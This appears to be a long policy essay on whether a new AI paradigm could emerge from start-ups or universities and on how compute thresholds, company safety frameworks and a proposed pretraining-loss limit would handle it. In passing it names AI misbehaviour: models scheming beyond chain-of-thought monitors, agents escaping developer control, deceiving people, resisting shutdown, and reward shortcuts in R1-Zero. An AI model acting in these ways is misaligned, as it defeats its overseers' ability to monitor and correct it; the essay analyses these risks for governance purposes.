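A team that claims its design is safe is more likely to test the claim properly if it has colleagues whose job is to look for dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many such people and publish much of the research on how leading models misbehave. The inventors of a new architecture might work somewhere with no safety researchers.

People often call some of these companies "safety-focused", but the label is disputed, above all for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and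 staff. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers also say that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signers, including Gary Marcus, several leaders of campaigns to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

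The signers object to what Anthropic builds and how it presents itself. They don't address how much safety research it does, which is what matters here, because a new paradigm could come from an organisation with or without a large safety team. The dropped commitments are a reason to doubt that even a large team could stop a dangerous project.

### Why outsiders could get there first

New learning methods cost little to try on a small scale. Google's researchers trained the biggest model in the original transformer paper in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips, which a university department could have afforded. Universities have also produced several of the alternatives to today's language models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton invented Mamba, and a group at Renmin University in Beijing led the work on LLaDA, a text-diffusion model. The large laboratories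 have less reason to look for replacements while scaling still works.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and put their papers and code online. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train the finished system. Once the method was known and developed, the actors able to train a superintelligence would "probably number in the tens of thousands" worldwide.

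That number depends almost entirely on how much compute the method needs. The table below gives the cost of three compute estimates, using the same rate as the earlier figure of $200,000 for a human lifetime's worth of compute.

| Compute for one training run | Where the estimate comes from | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP | Byrnes, for the finished method | $13,000 |
| $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP | A human lifetime of brain activity | $200,000 |
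| $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP | Greenblatt, for early, unfinished versions | $200 million |

At a cost of $13,000, an estimate of tens of thousands of actors looks low, since millions of people and small businesses could pay that much. The limit would be how many of them understood the method. At $200 million, the number is probably in the dozens. Greenblatt expects the cost to fall over some years, so both estimates could be right at different times, and the years in between would be the time to prepare for the larger number.

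### Who is working on alternatives

Start-ups have recently raised enough money to do more than build toy models. Many are "neolabs", companies founded in the past two years to build advanced AI, often by people who left Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Their founders know how the big laboratories work, but did not necessarily bring safety teams with them.

Ineffable Intelligence, in London, is the company closest to what Byrnes fears. Its founder, David Silver, used to run reinforcement learning at DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in it, describes systems that learn continuously and go beyond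 human knowledge. Such systems would keep learning after release and get their abilities from reward, and they might never acquire the human motives that language models get from imitation.

The company may be less strict in practice about avoiding human data. Three of Silver's new colleagues worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II by first imitating human players and then using reinforcement learning. They might well combine the two methods again.

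The British government's Sovereign AI announcement offers start-ups money, visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers, and mentions no safety conditions. That looks like a missed opportunity, because the government also runs AISI and could require start-ups that use its supercomputers to let AISI examine early versions of their systems. Google might have similar influence over Ineffable, which has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

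LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build systems that plan with world models. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts the company's value at $3.5 billion before the investment. AMI's *Official launch* (2026) promises AI that is "controllable and safe", and a company statement quoted in EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* mentions "an emphasis on safety and reliability". These statements describe a product, whereas the safety policies that large laboratories publish also list dangerous abilities, the tests for them and what the company will do if a model fails.

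LeCun's views suggest which dangers AMI will take seriously. He told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He considers this year's accidents "totally preventable" through better engineering. A company with that outlook may put useful effort into guardrails and secure test environments, but it has less reason to check whether its planner deceives people or resists being switched off.

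Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It has disclosed little about its method. On its website, the company promises to improve its AI "as fast as possible" and to keep its safety work ahead of the AI's abilities, but it gives no measure that outsiders could use to check this. It also announced that superintelligence would be its only product. That frees it from pressure to sell unfinished systems, but means that nobody outside the company would see how the early versions behaved. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually.

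Other start-ups focus on simulating the physical world. Emulate, founded by former DeepMind researchers, was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million funding round for Odyssey, according to *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (The Irish Times, 2026).

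Chinese laboratories have a different motive, because American export rules limit the chips they can buy. A method that needs less compute is worth more to them than to a company with plenty. DeepSeek, the best known, trained its 2025 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that include testing their models. University groups generally have nothing comparable, because ethics boards mostly protect people who take part in experiments, so they have no reason to look at a new learning algorithm.

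### What a large laboratory adds

The history of the transformer also supports the view that large companies have the advantage. The researchers needed only eight chips, but they worked at one of the world's richest technology companies, alongside people who had spent years on translation software. The transformer's advantage also grew with scale, so the groups with the most compute gained the most from it.

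Funding gives a rough measure of how far behind the start-ups are. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, about 75 times as much as Ineffable or AMI had raised. The transformer's efficiency gain over its predecessor was similar, at 77-fold. If money bought compute in proportion, a start-up with a comparable breakthrough could just about match a large laboratory using the old method, but only until the laboratory learned the new one. A university group with a thousandth of the large laboratory's compute would be at least 13 times short even with the breakthrough.

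Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much compute matters compared with know-how. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score $y$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute $C$:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+0.79\,\log_{10}C+\delta+\nu+\varepsilon$$

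Here $\delta$ is progress shared by the whole field, $\nu$ is the developer's own advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is specific to the model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. A developer with advantage $\nu$ gets the same result as a developer with no advantage that uses $10^{\nu/0.79}$ times as much compute.

Compute accounted for most of the performance at the frontier, and its share rose from 77% for the best model of the first period to 88% for the best of the last. The training compute of those two models differed by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared progress had only the effect of a 7.5-fold increase in compute. This favours the large laboratories, since a method would have had to be extraordinarily good to make up for a shortage of chips.

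Among small models, however, some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. The least compute any major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, or about 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. So smaller developers can find big savings, at least for modest abilities. Part of the saving may depend on compute spent on large models, though, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and Mertens and colleagues count only the compute used to train the small model.

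Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile turned compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this variation reflects specialised models and measurement error, but it suggests that a company's know-how is more a collection of choices that work well in some models and badly in others than a single recipe. A shortage of chips does not guarantee efficiency either. DeepSeek was estimated to be only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft, which has far more compute, was estimated to be 60.5 times as efficient.

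All 809 models in the study are language models, so the study provides little evidence about who will invent a different paradigm. It is better evidence about what happens after the invention, when the inventor has to compete with companies that own more computers.

Those companies can also buy a breakthrough made elsewhere. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and one of them co-founded Sakana AI, now one of the neolabs. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back another, Noam Shazeer. An inventor who needs a large data centre will often have to give its owner a share of the company or take a job with the owner.

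### A small model that looked like a breakthrough

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, announced a model that looked like the kind of discovery Byrnes describes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading language models, and learned from about 1,000 examples without any pretraining on text. Its inventors reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Some much larger models scored lower. The inventors credited a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details.

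The ARC Prize team, which runs the puzzles, published its own analysis in August. On puzzles it had kept hidden, the model scored 32%, which was still remarkable for its size. The team then removed or replaced parts of the design to find out which ones mattered:

- When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original.
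- The model repeatedly revises its own answer. One round of revision added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.
- When they trained the model only on the example grids of the puzzles it would be tested on, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for full training. Most of its success therefore came from practice on those particular puzzles, and it had learned little that carried over from others.

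Repeated revision, an older idea, contributed much more than the new architecture did. In October, a researcher at Samsung simplified the design to a single network with 7 million parameters, which scored higher.

Small groups' claims probably often go well beyond the facts, which makes real breakthroughs harder to notice. People who have seen several announcements turn out to be exaggerated will be slow to believe the next one. But this check took about seven weeks, needed little compute and was possible because the inventors had released their code. Safety teams could check every promising small model in the same way, testing both which parts matter and how its score grows with compute.

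### How fast the method behind R1 spread

OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret, but its lead lasted only three to five months. Google released a reasoning model in December, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February.

DeepSeek published its method along with R1's parameters, and the method spread in days. Within a week, a group in Hong Kong had used a similar method to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Researchers at Berkeley spent less than $30 teaching a smaller model to check and revise its answers in a number game.

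These copies were much weaker than R1. They also started from language models that other companies had pretrained and released for free, and later research found that some of those models already checked their own answers occasionally. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on the reasoning stage, in addition to about $6 million on the underlying model. A published idea therefore spreads in days, but only those who can pay for the rest of the system get its full effect. For brain-like AGI, the rest of the system might not be expensive if Byrnes is right about compute.

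A method's faults can spread with it. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released alongside R1, took many shortcuts in Thaman's tests. Anyone who copied its training method with a badly designed reward could expect similar shortcuts, whether or not they had staff to look for them.

### Three ways the origin could raise the risk

An inventor without safety staff is most dangerous if the first version is already powerful. If the method needs a huge training run before it becomes dangerous, the inventor will probably have sold it, published it or moved it to somebody else's data centre by then, and its safety will depend on the new owner. If ten chips are enough, safety will depend entirely on the inventor's judgment. The most likely case now may be in between, with a start-up taking a new method quite far before it needs a partner. Either Ineffable or AMI could pay for about five training runs at Greenblatt's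 figure of $200 million each, if it spent on nothing else.

Publication creates a different problem, because nobody can take a method back. Suppose each of $n$ groups has a chance $p$ of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If five large laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 5%. With 10,000 groups and a 0.01% chance each, it would be 63%. The real groups would not be independent, and defenders would have the new AI too, but it is hard to see how safety work at a few companies could offset the risk from so many other groups.

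Byrnes's two main fears, that AI could reach superintelligence quickly and that many people could build it, work against each other. If one team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two years and keeps its method secret, tens of thousands of others never get the chance to use it. Their number matters most if the method becomes public well before anyone has made it powerful, or if AI's capabilities rise gradually.

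The large laboratories are the main worry if the idea becomes public and rewards scale. They would all learn of it at the same time, and each would own enough chips to use it. Byrnes thinks the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, and a few companies own a large share of those chips. These companies have safety teams, which is an advantage over an unknown start-up. But the teams would need time to rebuild their tools, and a lead like OpenAI's with o1 lasts only a few months. If a company spent those months on interpretability, a competitor might release first. Such a race would put the most strain on promises to pause regardless of what competitors do, and Anthropic gave up its own promise before any new paradigm appeared.

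## Laws and company safety rules written for language models

A law can bind every competitor at once, unlike a company's promise to pause. But lawmakers have to define which systems and developers it covers, and so far they have mostly had leading language models in mind. Their definitions rest on the assumptions that a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of compute to train, comes from a large company, finishes training before its release, and produces language or images.

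### What the laws in force cover

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Its developer must document it and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act sets a compute threshold (an amount of training compute at which a legal duty begins) of $10^{25}$ operations, above which it presumes that a model has systemic risk.

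California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Brookings points out that California chose to require disclosure rather than restrict models' capabilities. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and focuses on large developers. Illinois passed a law modelled on both in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026).

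The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that SB 53 is meant to prevent incidents that seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, including ones in which a model evades its developer's control. The escape of a brain-like AGI would be this kind of incident, but the law would apply only if the AGI's developer had used enough compute.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

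Lawmakers had sensible reasons to base rules on the number of operations used in training. A developer knows the number before training starts, an inspector can estimate it from the chips and the running time, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But such a threshold would miss a dangerous system that needs little compute.

Take a single graphics chip that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second. A year has about $3.15\times10^{7}$ seconds, so in that time the chip performs

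$$10^{14}\times 3.15\times10^{7}\approx 3\times10^{21}$$

operations. That is about 3,000 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 30,000 times below California's. The table compares this with the estimates for brain-like AGI.

| Training run | Operations | Above $10^{23}$ (EU guidelines) | Above $10^{25}$ (EU systemic risk) | Above $10^{26}$ (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
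| One chip for a year | $3\times10^{21}$ | No | No | No |
| Byrnes's estimate for the finished method | $2\times10^{22}$ | No | No | No |
| A human lifetime of brain activity | $3\times10^{23}$ | Yes | No | No |
| Greenblatt's estimate for early versions | $3\times10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Greenblatt is right, the first useful versions would exceed every threshold. If the method needs as little compute from the start as Byrnes thinks, it would never reach any of them.

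The developer of the one-chip system would have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Much of the EU's AI Act regulates uses instead of models, so its ban on harmful manipulation would still apply. Its rules for high-risk systems, once they take effect, would also apply if someone used the system to screen job applicants or to control a safety part of a machine. Ordinary laws on negligence, fraud and hacking would apply everywhere. But nobody would have to test the system for dangerous abilities or tell a government that it existed.

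The Commission could close part of this gap by designating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if the model is far below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientists. The criteria include how autonomous a model is and how well it learns new tasks, which would fit brain-like AGI well. But the Commission would have to know about the system, and the Act exempts models used only for research before they reach the market. Byrnes expects hardly any public use before superintelligence, so a designation might come too late.

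Compute is also becoming a worse guide to language models' abilities. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the models that took less than this include some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the legal total may be higher than the figure for one run. Even so, some of the most capable models may not be "frontier models" under the law.

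Critics warned of this during the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they feared that a fixed threshold would come to cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficiently trained ones with worrying abilities. The numbers bear them out. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result 2.83-fold a year, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations now will in three years take

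$$\frac{10^{26}}{2.83^{3}}\approx 4.4\times10^{24}$$

which is below even the EU's threshold. A new architecture with a 77-fold gain, like the transformer's over the LSTM, would bring the figure down to $1.3\times10^{24}$ in one step.

### Developers without revenue

SB 53's strictest duties depend on a company's revenue. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so well-funded start-ups such as Ineffable, AMI and Safe Superintelligence could be exempt from those duties. If one of these companies had little revenue and used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model, it would have to report serious incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework.

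Lawmakers exempt small firms because a safety team and outside audits can cost a start-up nearly as much as they cost a large company. Representative Scott Franklin praised the first version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, for focusing on "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This focus is reasonable while advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but if a new paradigm made them cheap to build, the exemption could cover the most dangerous developer in the country.

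### Systems that keep learning or never write a word

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system that learned from its work would change every day, but perhaps no single change would be substantial.

Continued learning also makes the compute hard to count. Suppose 100,000 copies of a system each spent a year learning on one chip of the kind described above. Together they would perform about $3\times10^{26}$ operations, more than California's threshold, although each copy alone would fall far below it. Adding up their operations makes sense if the copies pool what they learn, but much less sense if they don't. SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer applies", which may not include learning in a customer's office.

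Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties once it has used more than about a third of the original training compute. Customers of a giant language model almost never use that much, but a copy of the one-chip system would reach that point after four months of learning at full speed. If the system counted as general-purpose, a customer could become its legal developer just by using it.

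A planner that puts out only motor commands fails the guidelines' usual test for a general-purpose model, however much compute went into it, because it generates no language, images or video. But the guidelines allow exceptions, and the Act's own definition doesn't mention language. A planner that only stacked boxes would not be a general-purpose model, and the rules for machinery would cover most of its dangers. One that could cook, repair cars and work in a laboratory would fit the Act's definition. It could presumably also type, so in practice it would produce language.

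SB 53 might be harder to apply to such a planner. It covers models trained on a "broad data set" and designed for "generality of output". AlphaZero had no data set in the ordinary sense. The developer of a general agent that learned in the same way could argue that the law didn't apply, even if training had taken $10^{27}$ operations. A court might well reject the argument, but the AI could become superintelligent before the court ruled.

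### Company safety frameworks

Governments increasingly leave the details of safety rules to the companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A framework usually names a trigger, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability, and the safeguards the company will then apply.

Most of the triggers would still apply under a new paradigm. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has one trigger for a model that could help a novice create a known biological threat, and a higher one for a model that could complete the whole process itself with laboratory equipment. The lower trigger is suited to a chatbot that gives advice, but a robot controller that produces no text could meet the higher one. Triggers for AI that speeds up AI research also don't depend on architecture.

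The testing schedule may carry over less well. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold gain in a model's "effective compute", or after six months of further training and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation with the efficiency of the method. Developers estimate it from trends in earlier models, and a new paradigm would have no such trends. The six-month rule would still work, but it would require only about four assessments during a two-year rise to superintelligence, and perhaps none during a faster one.

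Of all the parts of these rules, safeguards depend most on the architecture. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the chain of thought as an initial defence against models that might scheme against people. It added that models able to scheme in ways people cannot monitor may need further measures, which researchers were still developing. A planner without a chain of thought would need those further measures from the start. Filters that scan questions and answers for dangerous content are also designed for systems that communicate with people in language.

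A new architecture could also change what companies need to protect from theft. They now guard the file that contains a model's parameters, because a thief without it would have to spend a great deal on training. If training cost $13,000, the valuable secret would be the method, which might fit in a short document or an employee's memory. A company would then have to control who knew how the system worked, which is much harder to combine with outside safety research than guarding a file.

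### A common limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a limit based on what training achieves. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reached milestones in understanding and monitoring AI, possibly including a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

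For a successor to the transformer that still predicted text, a limit on loss would work better than a compute threshold, because it would stop the new design at the same quality of prediction as a transformer. A design that needed 1/77 of the compute could stay under a compute threshold. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase also prefers loss to compute, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

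Companies would first need a common unit for measuring loss. Developers usually report the average loss per token, but they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, giving each a total loss of 1,400. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,400 tokens and another's splits it into 2,000, the reported losses are 1.0 and 0.7, although both models predict equally well. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the problem. The companies would also have to use the same test text, since OpenAI now measures its loss on its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could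 assemble a common text fairly easily.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December but listed three drawbacks. One is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from Anthropic's version of a combined index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
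|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. So although a low loss suggests that a model is capable, models with a higher loss can be capable too.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

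Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming the measure. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also point out that it may be unclear what counts as gaming if a company trains its model for some purpose other than predicting the next token.

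New paradigms would raise that problem even if nobody intended to cheat. For many text-diffusion models, researchers can calculate only an upper bound on the loss. The bound may be well above the true value, which would make the model look less advanced than it is. Hybrids and looped transformers don't have this problem because they predict the next token in the ordinary way, so their loss is well defined.

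A planner like LeCun's doesn't assign probabilities to text, so it has no pretraining loss in this sense. It does have a prediction error, but JEPA measures that error in the network's own internal numbers, so no common limit could use it. If a developer divided all these numbers by ten and adjusted the rest of the network to match, the squared error would fall a hundredfold, but the planner would behave exactly as before.

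Researchers could still score a brain-like AGI on how well it guesses the next word of a text. But the score would be misleading, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at this task than even fairly small language models. A system as intelligent as a human scientist might therefore stay well within a limit meant to stop far less capable language models.

The limit could even make a new paradigm more likely. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning applies more strongly to systems that aren't pretrained on text, since the limit wouldn't restrict them at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also keep inventing better methods while they waited. Larsen and colleagues fear that rivals could steal these unused methods, or that a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. They still favour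 the proposal because it would slow progress for a time and companies could add to it later. Their reasoning is fair for language models, provided nobody takes compliance with the limit as evidence that other kinds of AI are safe.

### Rules that depend less on the architecture

Kaplan would add three measurements to loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies. Measurements of finished systems could apply to any paradigm, but they can be made only after training. Existing ability indexes consist of tests for language models, so a robot planner might have no score. Byrnes expects the new AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so a trigger based on such measurements might leave very little time to respond.

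Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. This rule would not require measuring loss. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. But a waiting period mainly slows the use of AI to improve AI, and Byrnes thinks a small human team could take the new paradigm to superintelligence without AI's help.

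Rules could also apply to companies instead of models. A law might require every developer that spends more than, say, $100 million a year on AI research to have a safety framework and accept inspections, whatever type of AI it builds. Research spending would be a better test than revenue because it would probably include well-funded start-ups. A spending test would miss university groups, and a company could split its research among several firms to stay under the threshold unless the law counted their spending together.

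Liability reaches developers of every size. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, include software, and courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning after its sale. The weakness is that a developer can't pay more than it owns. If an accident has probability $p$, does damage $D$ and the developer has assets $A$, its expected payment is at most

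$$p\times\min(D,A)$$

A 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected harm of $10 billion. A start-up with $1 billion could pay no more than that in damages, so its expected payment would be at most $10 million, and it would have little financial reason to spend more than $10 million on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help with accidents that insurers can afford to cover, but no payment could make up for a catastrophe that left no survivors.

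Governments can also revise their thresholds. The Commission can amend the EU's figure, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the state's definitions each year from 2027, although the legislature would have to approve them. Lowering the thresholds regularly could keep up with steady improvements to language models. It couldn't solve the problem of brain-like AGI, because a threshold of $2\times10^{22}$ operations would cover any training run that cost about $13,000, and nearly all of those would be harmless.

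Inspectors inside companies might notice a new paradigm before it produced a finished model. They could see which small experiments improved unusually fast with scale and where managers were moving staff and chips. They would need the right to follow early research, and some would need to know about more than language models. They would still miss a new paradigm developed at a company the government hadn't thought to inspect.

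### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
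|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, suits products but would do less about a system that was dangerous during development, as Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be. The SAFE AI draft would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. The government could also limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which might include the number of chips or the use of AI researchers. As with the state laws, the effect of these measures would depend largely on whether the definition of a frontier model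 included a small system with an unfamiliar design.

The draft's liability rule would cover unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, so it would apply to an agent that escaped its developer's control, whatever the agent's architecture. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A two-year rise to superintelligence that began the day the bill became law would be three-quarters over by then. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but this would help only if someone recognised the emergency.

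### Whether governments can regulate toy models

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that regulating researchers who experiment with toy models would be "a hell of an ask", and he thinks it so unlikely to happen that even discussing it is a waste of time. He also thinks it would help only marginally for governments to know where the largest data centres are and what they are running, because the finished system would not need a giant data centre.

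He is probably right about a general ban. Millions of people own suitable chips, and a toy model that will lead to AGI may look like one that won't. In the 1990s the United States tried to control the export of strong encryption software, but the code spread online and the government dropped most of the controls by 2000. A ban on small machine learning experiments would be even harder to enforce, and it would also stop a lot of safety research.

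Governments have other ways to influence research, though. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) support Byrnes's view that limits on hardware cannot prevent all progress. In their experiments on small language models, combining methods that work at any scale raised efficiency up to 3.5-fold without extra compute. They conclude that oversight should extend to research on algorithms, by anticipating and perhaps guiding it. Larsen and colleagues go further and would limit companies' progress on pretraining methods as well as their large training runs.

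Neither proposal requires inspecting every gaming computer. Public funders could ask for a safety review before they pay to scale up a new learning method. Biology offers a partial precedent, since American laboratories need approval to work with certain dangerous pathogens, even if the laboratory is small and its equipment is cheap. The precedent is only partial because nobody can yet list dangerous learning algorithms in advance, the way regulators list dangerous pathogens.

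A rule could instead depend on results. Developers might have to notify a regulator, in confidence, if a system that learned without human text began to match language models on general tasks, or if a new method's advantage grew steeply with compute. Honest researchers could comply with little effort, and the regulator could then arrange tests before anyone attempted a much larger run. Secretive groups would ignore the rule, and if Byrnes is right about compute, one such group might be enough to defeat its purpose. If Greenblatt is right, the group would still need a large data centre for its early versions, which governments could find.
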